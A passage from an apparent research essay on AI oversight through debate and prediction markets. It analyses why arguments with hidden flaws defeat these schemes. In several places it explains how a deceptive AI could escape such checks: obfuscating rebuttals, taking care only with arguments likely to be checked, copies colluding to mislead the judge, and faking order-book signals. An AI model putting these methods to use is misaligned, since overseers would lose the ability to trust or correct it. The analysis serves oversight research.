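In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that what matters is how quickly exploring the argument gives evidence about which debater is dishonest. Here that evidence comes very slowly. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can run so many checks doesn't need a clever debate. Both sides could write out their whole proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

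Punishing the occasional failure more heavily doesn't help much either. If getting away with the false argument is worth 1, the penalty for getting caught has to exceed 1,023 to deter it. But if the judge gets one step in a hundred wrong, the honest debater loses 1.00% of debates and the dishonest one loses 1.10%. With a penalty that large, honest debating would also have a negative expected value.

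### Pricing each step separately

A market could price each step at 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. For the false claim's argument, these prices are exactly right. They add up to 1,023, which is what the 1,024 shares will pay, so nobody who is unable to find the flaw can expect to profit by trading them. But multiplying them as if the steps were independent gives

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 0.37

for the whole argument, although the argument certainly fails.

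The same single-step prices would also fit a very good argument. Suppose all the steps rely on one definition, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong. Then the steps either all hold or all fail, so each step is worth 0.999, as is the whole argument. So the single-step prices fit any price for the whole argument from 0 to 0.999. The market needs shares in combinations of steps, including one that pays only if all 1,024 hold.

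There are about 10^308 possible patterns of true and false steps, far too many to price individually. Repeatedly halving the argument and pricing each block requires only 1,023 extra shares, one for each pair of steps, each block of four, and so on up to the whole argument. In the flawed argument, the share for a block of m steps should cost 1 − m/1,024. The share for half the argument should therefore cost 0.50, whereas multiplying the single-step prices would give 0.61.

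Even correct prices on combinations may not distinguish the two arguments. If both kinds are equally common and traders can't tell them apart, the correct price for the whole argument is 0.50 in both cases. Selling the claim makes sense only if a trader has some other reason to think it false.

### Halving the argument in prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, it takes ten halvings to get from the main claim to a single step. Halving has a ρ of 2, so the stakes double each round, from 1/1,024 for the bet on the main claim to 1 for the judge's ruling. The initial reward for a matching answer is 1/2,048.

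Suppose the prover defends the false claim, and the estimator correctly gives it a probability of 0. When the prover splits the argument in half, the estimator gives the first half a 50% chance of being sound. It gives the second half a 0% chance of being sound if the first is sound, and a 100% chance if the first is flawed. Every draw from these probabilities contains exactly one flawed half, so the estimator has stayed consistent and the prover earns nothing.

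The prover continues with one half of the argument, which has a 0.50 probability of being sound, and splits it into two quarters. The estimator gives the first quarter a probability of 0.75. It gives the second 0.67 if the first is sound and 1 if it isn't. The probability that both are sound is 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.50, which matches the probability for the half. As the prover keeps halving, the next blocks get 7/8, then 15/16, and the final single step gets 1,023/1,024. A prover who buys at that price gains 1/1,024 almost every time and loses 1,023/1,024 once in 1,024 debates, for an average gain of zero.

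The conditional probabilities are essential. An estimator that treated the halves as independent would give each a 50% chance of being sound, and so give the whole argument a 25% chance after first giving it 0%. The prover could bet on that gap and on a smaller one after each later split, earning 1/4,096, then 1/8,192, and so on, for a total of almost 1/2,048. An honest prover earns 1/2,048 for a true claim that the estimator accepts, so obfuscation would pay about as well as honesty.

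An honest estimator accepts the true claim and pays that 1/2,048. But it could instead deny the claim and reuse the probabilities it gave the false one: 0, 1/2, 3/4 and so on. These are just as consistent here, so the prover can't expect to profit until the judge rules. When the judge finds that a step priced at 1,023/1,024 is true, the prover gains 1/1,024. The estimator loses twice as much by denying the claim as by accepting it, as the protocol intends, but both amounts are tiny. If the judge wrongly rejects one true step in 1,024, the prover's expected gain falls to zero.

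Such small rewards also require a very accurate estimator. For the equilibrium theorem with a tolerance of 10%, they increase the bound on the estimator's size by a factor of about 420 million.

Slower growth in the stakes makes the initial reward larger, but it can penalize honesty more than lying. Suppose each round's stakes are only 1.5 times the last, which would suit arguments that rest on two out of three subclaims. The estimator now loses about 0.0116 by accepting the true claim. It still loses only about 0.0010 by denying it, because the judge's ruling is still at full stakes. The estimator therefore does better to call the true claim false, even though its doubts about each step are no larger than those it rightly had about the flawed argument.

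An argument can cause trouble even if only part of it is a chain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects most computations in practice to have at least one unstable point, and it lists a better definition of stability among its open problems.

### Market making without a known flaw

Market making can leave the false claim with a stable price of 1. Suppose the judge accepts two kinds of argument, as in Hubinger's proof about adding lists. The judge can see whether a single step is true, and accepts that a block is sound if the predictor labels both its halves sound. There are 2,047 questions, one for each of the 1,024 single steps and 1,023 blocks.

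If the predictor calls everything sound, it gives eleven wrong answers, one about the false step and ten about the blocks that contain it. Each wrong answer about a block follows from the answers about its two halves, so citing those answers changes nothing. The adversary could overturn all eleven by showing the judge the false step, but it doesn't know which step is false.

Hubinger's proof assumes that the adversary can exploit any wrong price. A hidden flaw breaks this assumption at the bottom of the argument, where the proof by induction starts. Some argument would still change the price, but the adversary can't find it. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger suggested sometimes training on the smaller questions directly. A question picked at random would have a 1 in 2,047 chance of being about the false step, and the next argument would have its flaw somewhere else.

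The adversary can still use evidence from outside the argument. If a reliable test shows that the claim is false, the judge may accept the test without knowing which step failed. The judge may also treat the absence of an objection as evidence that the argument is sound. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the adversary would have been to find a flaw. Starting from even odds, if the adversary finds 99% of flaws, the absence of an objection makes the argument 99% likely to be sound. If the adversary can only pick a step at random, the chance is 50.02%, even though the judge sees the same thing in both cases.

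Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why an honest debater may fail to persuade the judge that an opponent would have found any flaw. The claim may be false, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only from experience that is hard to explain. They note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

A commenter on their post suggested debating whether an argument was of the suspicious kind. They agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater might be relying on a feeling, from having done many physics problems, that this approach makes things messy. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a programming example in which a code change puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has bugs, though even its author may not know where. A programmer might reject the change on sight, but a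 judge who has never read code may have no reason to, and the price would follow the judge's opinion.

The price of the true claim can fall in the same way. If the judge believes that most 1,024-step arguments contain a mistake, the adversary can lower the price just by mentioning the argument's length. Since the judge can't check every step, there may be no reply that raises it again.

### Learning from similar arguments

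A logical inductor doesn't need anyone to find the flaw if there is another way to refute the claim, such as the primality test in the RSA-2048 example. When there is no such refutation yet, the prices can still reflect how often similar arguments have failed. Suppose AIs keep producing arguments like these, full checks eventually settle each one, and 30% turn out to be flawed. If no efficient trader can predict which ones, the price of "this argument is sound" approaches 0.70 for both the true claim's argument and the false claim's. That price is well calibrated and could help an overseer decide how far to trust long arguments in general, but it can't show which of these two to trust.

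Someone also has to settle the cases. Estimating a 30% failure rate to within five percentage points takes about 320 settled cases with ordinary sampling, and checking every step in 320 arguments means checking about 330,000 steps. A logical inductor might need many more cases, since its theorems set no limit on how long its prices take to become accurate.

The settled cases also have to resemble the new one. Short arguments and arguments whose conclusions can be tested independently are the easiest to settle. If 5% of those are flawed but 40% of the others are, traders who learned only from the settled cases would price one of the others at 0.95 when its real chance of being sound was 0.60. Garrabrant and colleagues' calibration results wouldn't correct this, because they cover only sentences that eventually settle. An AI that could tell which of its arguments people would check might widen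 the gap by being careful only with those.

| Scheme | False claim with one hidden flaw | True claim with no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One random check | Passes 1,023 times in 1,024 | Always passes |
| Single-step prices, multiplied | 0.37 | 0.37 if the steps look equally doubtful |
| Prover-estimator debate, stakes doubling | Prover earns 0 on average | Prover earns 1/2,048, or 1/1,024 if the estimator denies the claim |
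| Market making | The judge's final belief | The judge's final belief |
| Logical induction, 30% of similar arguments flawed | About 0.70 before settlement | About 0.70 before settlement |

Prover-estimator debate distinguishes the two claims here because the estimator already has the information to identify the true one. Because of the stakes, the estimator does slightly worse if it hides this information than if it reveals it. Market making could use the same information only through an argument that the judge accepts.

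### Paying for information at its final value

Hubinger's adversary gets as much reward for moving a forecast away from the truth as for moving it closer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) propose rewarding each message according to how useful it looks at the end, in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*. They present this "marginal value mechanism" as an extension of market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts.

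They start with a problem in selling information. A buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it, and may still misjudge its value afterwards. In their example, a judge has to forecast an event that is 10% likely. The seller knows a persuasive fact that would raise the judge's estimate to 40%, and context that would then lower it to 20%.

Suppose the seller's pay depends on how much better the judge thinks the forecast has become just after reading the message. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare the gains in log score if the event happens, which are log(0.4) − log(0.1), or 1.39, for the fact alone and 0.69 for the fact with its context. Averaged over the judge's new probabilities, the gains are 0.31 and 0.04. By either measure, the seller earns more by leaving out the context.

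A judge who knew that the seller had the context might infer from the seller's silence that the context was unfavourable. In the example, the context could also have been favourable, raising the estimate to 50%, and the seller would then have shown it. But a judge overseeing a stronger AI often won't know what it could have mentioned.

In the proposed mechanism, copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, take turns to add information. The process ends when the next copy expects to gain nothing by adding more. Let a_n be the action the judge would choose after the first n messages, U the value of an action to the judge, and c_n the cost of message n. The copy that wrote message n receives

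R_n = E[U(a_n) − U(a_(n−1)) | all messages] − c_n.

The judge calculates every reward at the end, using everything the copies have revealed. In the forecasting example, suppose messages are free, the first copy gives only the persuasive fact, and the second adds the context. The first copy receives −0.05, because the judge now thinks 40% was a worse forecast than 10%, and the second receives 0.09. If the first copy had revealed both facts, it would have received 0.04, so it no longer gains by hiding the context.

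The rewards add up to how much better the judge's last action is than the first, as judged at the end, minus the costs. If one copy misleads the judge and another restores the original action, their rewards before costs sum to zero. Hubinger's adversary in the earlier example could earn 0.8 for moving the forecast by 0.4 and back.

The copies could still cooperate to leave the judge with a falsely favourable view, because they all benefit from a larger total. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore don't fix the number of copies in advance. They expect that the copies won't cooperate this way if another copy might expose the deception.

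Their theorem describes the equilibrium in which each copy chooses its best message, knowing how later copies will respond. The first copy gives the "inextensible" message that the judge values most on reading it. A message is inextensible if any apparently profitable addition to it would meet a successful reply. All the later copies stay silent.

The definition borrows from debate, where a good opening argument has an answer to every objection. But in equilibrium no later copy speaks, so the judge values the first message using that message alone. The false 1,024-step argument could therefore win if no copy could find its flaw and the judge accepted no outside evidence against it.

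### When the truth costs too much to defend

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want the AI to give whatever information is best according to everything it knows. The judge would then act as if they were as well informed as the AI, which is the "extrapolated volition" of the title. Their second example shows that their mechanism doesn't achieve this.

The judge has to choose between A and B, and at first expects A to be worth 1 and B to be worth 0. One fact reverses those values. A second refutes the first and makes A look better again. A third refutes the second, so B is the right choice given everything the AI knows. The first two facts cost little to provide, but the third costs 100.

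If the first copy reveals the first fact, the second copy can earn about 1 by refuting it. The first copy then loses about 1 because the judge thinks switching to B was a mistake. A third copy could correct the judge, but it would earn 1 and lose 100. So the first copy says nothing, and the judge chooses A.

Any cost above 1 would have the same effect as a cost of 100, because the judge gains only 1 by choosing correctly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove, but have not proved, that the judge's loss can never exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right information. In this example, a limit of 100 would not help a judge who can lose only 1.

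In the example with options A and B, the truth is hard to defend. Obfuscation creates a similar problem by hiding the flaw in a false argument, which makes the argument hard to attack. A dishonest AI could also use obfuscation against a true claim, by replying with a long rebuttal whose flaw nobody can find. The rebuttal then serves as the second fact, and its refutation as the third.

Even an allegation that one of the 1,024 steps is false, without naming which, could be enough if the judge takes it seriously. Suppose the judge would gain 1 by accepting the true claim, and showing that one step holds uses up c of that gain. A full defence uses up 1,024c, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 1/1,024. The judge could ignore objections that don't name a step, but an honest opponent of the false argument may be unable to name one. Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate applies here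 too.

An important difference between the two problems is what the AI knows. In the example with options A and B, the AI has the third fact and knows what it costs, so defending the truth would be worthwhile if the decision were worth 200 to the judge. With an obfuscated argument, no copy knows which step is false, so the honest debater has to search for it, and a dishonest debater can make the search longer. Ten more rounds of the logical construction increase the number of steps from 1,024 to about a million, but add only 20 statements to what the debater has to write in a recursive debate, which follows only one branch.

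## What it costs to pay traders to look for flaws

A trader who finds a flaw can profit from it only if somebody takes the other side of the trade. A market is liquid if traders can buy or sell immediately without moving the price much. An election market may be liquid, but a market on step 517 of a long argument probably won't be. If only one person knows that step's price is wrong, they may find nobody to trade with, which would leave the price uncorrected.

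The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. An ordinary market can't obtain that person's information in this case. Low liquidity also sustains itself, because potential traders stay away when they expect nobody to trade with. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Splitting an argument into subclaims makes this problem worse by spreading the same traders over many more markets.

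### Why rational traders may refuse to trade

Having many traders may not help. Suppose a stranger offers to sell you shares in a step at 0.90. The stranger can gain only what you lose, so the offer is a reason to think the shares are worth less. You could bid 0.80, but if the stranger accepts, that is a reason to think even 0.80 is too much. If you both started with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and care only about the money, you will never agree on a trade that you both expect to profit from.

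Trading can still make sense for people who want to reduce a risk. A farmer may sell wheat in advance at a slightly low price to avoid the risk of a lower one later, but hardly anyone needs insurance against step 517 being false. Hanson notes that real markets attract more speculation than this argument predicts, perhaps because people are irrational or like to show off their expertise. He doubts that new markets could attract much more speculation without drawing it away from existing ones.

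If a patron who wants the information subsidizes the market, the traders can gain as a group, and an informed trader's profit no longer has to come from another trader. In AI oversight, the patron would be the developer who wants the argument checked.

### Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson's way of paying the subsidy is an automated market maker that trades with the patron's money. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, analyses its costs. Suppose exactly one of n outcomes will happen, and let q_i be the number of shares sold so far in outcome i. The market maker keeps track of a cost function,

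C(q) = b · ln Σ exp(q_i/b),

and a trader whose order changes the quantities from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ_j exp(q_j/b),

so the prices always add up to 1. The patron chooses b, which determines how many shares a trader must buy to move a price. A larger b makes the market more liquid and costs the patron more.

Suppose b is 100 and a claim starts at 0.50. A trader who raises the price to 0.90 buys about 220 shares for 161, gaining 59 if the claim is true and losing 161 if it is false. A trader who moves the price of the outcome that happens from p to p′ earns b · ln(p′/p). This is the trader's logarithmic score minus the previous trader's, so each trader earns money only by improving on the last price. If a second trader lowers the claim's price from 0.90 to 0.60, the price of "false" rises from 0.10 to 0.40, and that trader gains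 139 if the claim proves false.

The scores in between cancel out, so the patron's total cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade. If all n outcomes start at equal prices, the patron can lose at most b · ln n, which happens when the last price of the true outcome is 1. With two outcomes and b = 100, the limit is about 69. Hanson's lone expert can trade too, because the market maker always quotes a price.

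### Paying for a search through 1,024 steps

In the 1,024-step argument with one hidden flaw, each step starts with a 1/1,024 chance of being false. A trader who finds the false step can raise that probability to 1 and earn b · ln 1,024, or about 6.93b. But a trader who checks a true step can only raise its price from 1,023/1,024 to 1, which earns about 0.001b. Fully checking one random step therefore earns, on average,

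(1/1,024) · 6.93b + (1,023/1,024) · 0.00098b ≈ 0.0077b.

If a check costs c, nobody will pick a step at random and check it unless b is more than about 129c.

The average payment is b times the entropy of the price, the same measure of uncertainty that appears in the loss of Hubinger's predictor. The payment is largest at a price of 0.50 and falls towards zero as the price approaches 0 or 1.

| Chance that the step is false | Average payment for checking it | b needed to cover a cost of c |
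|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69b | 1.4c |
| 1 in 25 | 0.17b | 6c |
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.0077b | 129c |
| 1 in 2,048 (half of such arguments have a flaw) | 0.0042b | 237c |
| 1 in 102,400 (one such argument in 100 has a flaw) | 0.00012b | 8,200c |

The rule therefore pays well for settling open questions but poorly for double-checking what everyone already believes, which includes nearly every step of an obfuscated argument. On average, Hubinger's adversary would earn 256 times as much for settling a claim with even odds as for checking one of the 1,024 steps. Under the logarithmic rule, it would earn about 89 times as much.

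If all the traders know equally little, the market doesn't make checking any cheaper. With b at 129c and a separate market for each step, the patron pays an average of 1,024c to have every step checked, the same as it would cost to hire people to do it. A single market for guessing which step is false doesn't save money either. A trader who keeps searching until the flaw turns up earns 6.93b for about 512 checks, so b has to be at least 74c, and the patron pays about 512c, the cost of those checks.

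A market saves money when some traders have a hunch about which step is false. If a trader has reason to give one step a 10% chance of being false, checking it earns about 0.69b on average, so b only has to exceed 1.4c. The patron doesn't need to know who has such a hunch. With an obfuscated argument, nobody has a useful hunch about the steps, but a trader with independent evidence against the main claim can still earn up to 0.69b by selling that claim, starting at a price of 0.50.

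The cost of checking also limits how accurate prices can become. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that prices can't reflect all information when information is expensive to gather, because if they did, nobody could recover the cost of gathering it. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) gives examples in which traders spend too much effort finding information or deliberately delay reporting what they know.

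### Planting errors for checkers to find

The designers of TrueBit faced the same problem with rare errors. TrueBit, described in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017), pays strangers to run computations that are too large for the Ethereum network. Anyone can dispute an answer, and the two sides then narrow the dispute round by round until the network has only one small step to check, much as in recursive debate.

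Paying people to check answers gives them no reason to check carefully, and a reward for finding errors attracts nobody if errors hardly ever occur. TrueBit therefore forces the person doing the computation to submit a wrong answer at random, about once in 1,000 tasks. Whoever reports it wins a jackpot, which must be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check to cover the checks that find nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost.

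An AI developer could plant flaws too. If one argument in 100 has a real flaw and the developer adds a planted one to every tenth argument, the b needed falls from about 8,200c to about 920c. This works only if traders can't tell planted flaws from real ones. TrueBit's checkers can find any error by redoing the computation, but the real flaw in an obfuscated argument may be far harder to find than any the developer knows how to plant. Traders could then profit from finding planted flaws and still miss the real one.

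### Pricing combinations of claims

The market also has to price combinations of steps. Hanson showed that, for the same b, one logarithmic market covering every combination costs the patron no more than separate markets on the individual claims. In the 1,024-step example, the average cost is at most 6.93b for the combined market and 7.93b for the separate ones.

The prices are hard to compute because the formula adds up a term for every possible pattern of true and false steps. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, proved that computing exact prices is #P-hard even when traders can make only very simple bets. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. In one of their examples, a horse race, every bet has the form "horse A finishes in position N". A computer can quickly match willing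 buyers and sellers of these bets, but it can't quickly compute the prices that a logarithmic market maker should quote unless every other #P problem can be solved quickly too.

Some arguments have a simpler structure. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which claims depend directly on which others. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock 2012) works out which bets a market can accept without changing the structure of certain networks. An argument split repeatedly into halves forms a tree, which is easy to handle. But if steps 12, 340 and 907 all use the same doubtful definition, a trader who notices will want to bet on those three together, which links distant branches of the tree. Hanson points out that the networks people find plausible usually have too many such links for exact calculation.

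Approximate prices give traders a way to profit without checking anything. Suppose the market maker prices "every step in the first half is true" at 0.52 and "some step in the first half is false" at 0.50. A trader can sell one share of each for 1.02 in total and later pay out exactly 1. If the approximation keeps making the same error, the trader can repeat the sale, and Hanson warns that the patron becomes a "money pump". Chen, Ghosh and colleagues note that the loss could be infinite.

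Hanson proposes running several market makers, each of which prices a small group of claims exactly. Traders can still profit when two market makers set inconsistent prices, but only up to the total subsidy. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan later found ways to approximate prices without adding to the patron's maximum loss. These designs limit the patron's loss, but some of the subsidy may go to traders who correct inconsistent prices rather than to those who look for flaws.

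### Slow settlement and limited budgets

A share that is certain to pay 1 in a year is worth only about 0.95 today to someone who can earn 5% elsewhere. A price of 0.95 may therefore reflect either doubt about the outcome or the wait for payment. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates this discount from prediction-market contracts whose outcome was almost certain. Correcting for the discount removed roughly 48% to 88% of the effect that time to settlement had on their prices.

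Even a short delay in settlement matters for the 1,024 steps, because buying a true step at 1,023/1,024 earns about 0.1%, the same as a week's interest at 5% a year. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines whether paying traders interest on their positions would help. It predicts that without interest, markets that take longer to settle will have less trading and less accurate prices.

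Traders also need enough money to cover their losses. Otherwise they can collect if they win a bet and go bankrupt if they lose, leaving the patron unpaid. The budget caps in logical induction also limit losses. In Hanson's market, the required deposit grows without limit as a trader pushes a price towards 0 or 1. A trader who has found the false step but can deposit only b can raise the market's probability that the step is false from 1/1,024 to 0.63. Raising it to 0.99 requires a deposit of 4.6b, or about 594c if b is 129c. The deposit matters less if the judge can rule on the step immediately.

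### Settling claims at random or against a later report

To save the judge's time, a patron could have the judge settle only a random sample of claims. If the judge settles one claim in 100 and the patron multiplies b by 100, traders expect the same profit as before and the patron pays the same on average. But deposits also become 100 times larger, and the judge still has to be able to settle any claim that might be sampled.

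For claims that nobody can settle, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last trader's report in place of the truth. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and state a probability. After each report, the market closes with some small probability. If the last report is r, a trader who moved the price from p to p′ receives

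r · ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

For example, a trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80 earns 0.33 if the last report is 0.90. The last k traders receive a flat fee instead.

The last trader is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because they have seen everyone else's reports and have their own information. The gap of k traders prevents manipulation. If the next trader's report determined the payment, a trader could exaggerate to make that report more certain, since confident agreement pays more than hesitant agreement. With enough independent information in between, the exaggeration has almost no effect, and Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is then an equilibrium.

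Their formula shows how large the gap has to be. Suppose each trader has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. A gap of 45 traders is then enough to keep a trader's expected value for the final report within one percentage point of their honest belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 149 traders.

A hidden flaw provides much weaker clues. Suppose each trader checks one random step of an argument that may contain a single flaw, and wrongly reports a flaw once in 10,000 checks. The formula then gives a gap of about 48,000 traders for an argument of 1,024 steps. The proof also assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, that their clues are independent once the answer is fixed, and that every trader knows at least something. Srinivasan and colleagues left open what happens when information takes effort to acquire. If no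 trader can find the flaw, including the last one, the market may settle on whatever answer the argument made plausible.

Honest reporting is one of several equilibria. In another, everyone repeats the starting price, but nobody earns anything, so traders have a reason to avoid it. In a third, everyone swaps "yes" and "no", which pays exactly as well as telling the truth if the price starts at 0.50. A group that controls the last report can also profit whether or not the claim is true. One member moves the price from 0.50 to 0.99 and earns 0.64 when another confirms it at the end. Because the market closes at random, the group would need to hold many of the places in line to rely on this.

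*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, argues that a conventional market settled on its own final price is a bubble, because nothing else gives the shares value. It treats Srinivasan and colleagues' design as different, closer to scoring people against their peers. They had not tested the design on real traders when they proposed it.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade et al., 2026) instead proposes paying traders for evidence as well as for better prices. When no outside event can settle a question, the market draws an answer at random, with odds that depend on how much of the evidence supports each answer. The paper's main example is deciding which of two language models is better at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question. Counting evidence works badly for a chain of reasoning, because 1,023 true steps would outweigh the single false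 one. With the temperature parameter in the formula for the odds set to 1, the market would declare the flawed argument sound 73% of the time. The payment for evidence is proportional to the entropy of the price, so it too is small for steps that everyone believes.

### When the traders are models in training

Several of these problems disappear if the traders are models. They earn reward instead of money, so the developer can multiply b by any number without spending more. Models have nowhere else to invest, and the developer can give them any budget. The developer can also require them to trade, so the no-trade argument loses its force.

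The developer still has to pay for the judge's time and the computing time for checks, and a larger b reduces neither. Rewards also remain rare. For random checks in the 1,024-step argument, the standard deviation of the payment is about 28 times its average, so a model would need thousands of checks to learn reliably how much a check earns on average. Slow settlement also delays training, because a developer can't train on a result before it arrives. Errors in approximate prices could do more damage than in a human market, since training would reward a model for exploiting them just as it would for finding a flaw.

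Models don't necessarily learn from each other's trades, even when a market maker guarantees them a trading partner. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), groups of three models received private clues and traded through a logarithmic market maker. When the puzzle required several layers of reasoning about what the others knew, the median probability across markets for the correct outcome was 0.50, no better than chance.

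Copies of one model are also poor substitutes for independent traders. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of copies of a small Llama model. By their formula, N traders with error correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders, and adding more copies can't raise that number above 1.43. A self-resolving market that needs 45 independent reports couldn't get them from copies. Using different model families reduced the correlation to 0.40, which raises the limit only to 2.5.

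Mixing models may not prevent collusion either. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that, in simulated auctions, groups of sellers using different models were not always less prone to collude than groups using a single model. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tested how trained trading agents responded when a rival cut its prices. It concluded that market outcomes alone can neither establish collusion nor rule it out, so an overseer cannot rely on prices and profits to detect it.

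## Evidence from markets with human traders

Economists have manipulated markets since at least the 1990s to see whether other traders push the price back. Most early attempts failed, and a 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation hardly affected prices beyond a short transition. Later experimenters gave the manipulator more money and better information, or followed prices for weeks instead of minutes, and got different results.

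### Paying traders to distort a price

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*, had participants trade a share that would pay one of three amounts. If it was going to pay the highest, half the traders learned that it wouldn't pay the lowest, and the other half learned that it wouldn't pay the middle one. No trader could work out the value alone, but together they had enough information to do so. In the manipulation sessions, some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, so they wanted a high price whatever the share was worth. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

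Hanson and his colleagues took their design from a 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder that rested on only a few observations. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger attempt to reproduce the 1988 experiment's key findings largely failed, although markets with a modified design did pool their traders' information. Hanson and his colleagues had reproduced the original result in their own sessions, so their experiment shows that a market that already pools information can resist attempts to push its price in a known direction. Such markets may be harder to create than their experiment suggests.

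In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who saw only the market and had to guess whether a share was worth 0 or 100. Each ordinary trader had a private clue that was right two times in three. Some markets also had manipulators, who shared a target value chosen without regard to the truth and earned more when more observers guessed it. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers guessed no less accurately than in markets without them.

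*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market where the other traders know that someone wants to move the price but are unsure what price that person is aiming for. In the model, they discount whatever push they expect, so the average target has no effect. The unpredictable part of the push makes prices more accurate on average, because it raises informed traders' profits and so gives more people a reason to become informed. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains that manipulators act like noise traders, people whose trades have nothing to do with what the asset is worth.

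Noise traders make other people more willing to trade, because an offer may come from an uninformed manipulator rather than someone who knows more. But the extra profit from trading against them improves the price only if someone can become informed with reasonable effort, which may be impossible when an argument is obfuscated.

The theory also assumes that the manipulator's target is unrelated to the truth. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed that assumption. Eight traders, each with 300 units of cash, traded shares worth 0 or 100 in 20 three-minute periods. Their clues about the shares' value were again right two times in three. In 16 of the 20 periods of one session, they were joined by a manipulator who knew the true value and had 1,200 units, a third of all the cash. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much money forecasters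 watching the market put on the wrong outcome, so trading losses didn't reduce it.

Deck and colleagues compared the average price in each period with the price that would have reflected all eight clues. The correlation was 0.69 without manipulators and 0.02 in the session with them. A third session, with the extra cash but no manipulator, had a correlation of 0.59, so the extra cash alone did not explain the drop to 0.02. Forecasters with no previous experience did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their bets and the true outcome.

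The manipulators made a profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they traded, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their cash. The ordinary traders had little chance of learning to bet against the manipulators, who followed no obvious pattern. In the last four periods, two pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth and one kept it flat.

The experiment favoured the manipulator by design, and Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind. Even without a manipulator, prices were a poor guide to the share's value, averaging 61 when it was worth nothing and 71 when it was worth 100. Still, a trader who knows the truth, has plenty of money and wants only to mislead is a fair model of a deceptive AI in an oversight market. A developer can cap each AI trader's budget, but this does little if many copies of the same model push the price in the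 same direction.

Manipulators left some traces in the trading data. When they were present, trading rose from about 16 trades a period to about 26, and prices stayed closer to 50. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, so the balance of unfilled orders still indicated the true value. The best forecasters in that session watched the orders and ignored the price. Deck and colleagues asked whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit forecasters who trust the orders. An AI trained against an overseer who relied on unfilled orders would have an incentive to learn to fake them.

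### Random bets in 817 online markets

Laboratory markets last minutes and involve a handful of people. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where users bet a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets, on subjects such as elections, wars and AI progress, to three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five percentage points in the first group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by five in the second, and did nothing in the third.

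The markets had an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet, and none had fewer than ten. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 units of the currency to move, so each bet cost at most about $2.

| Time since the bet | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | About 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

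Most of the early correction came in the first week, and more than half of the gap remained after 60 days. The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly three to eight points. Events priced near 40% on Manifold had happened about 40% of the time, so a set of markets can be well calibrated overall even if almost anyone can shift an individual price.

Prices recovered faster in busier markets. Where someone had traded in the 24 hours before the bet, about half of the push disappeared within a week, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. The reversal was 33% in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the rest. It was 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23% for the others, but only 9% of the markets were in the Metaculus group and the difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi did not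 assign these features at random, so busier markets may also have differed in other ways.

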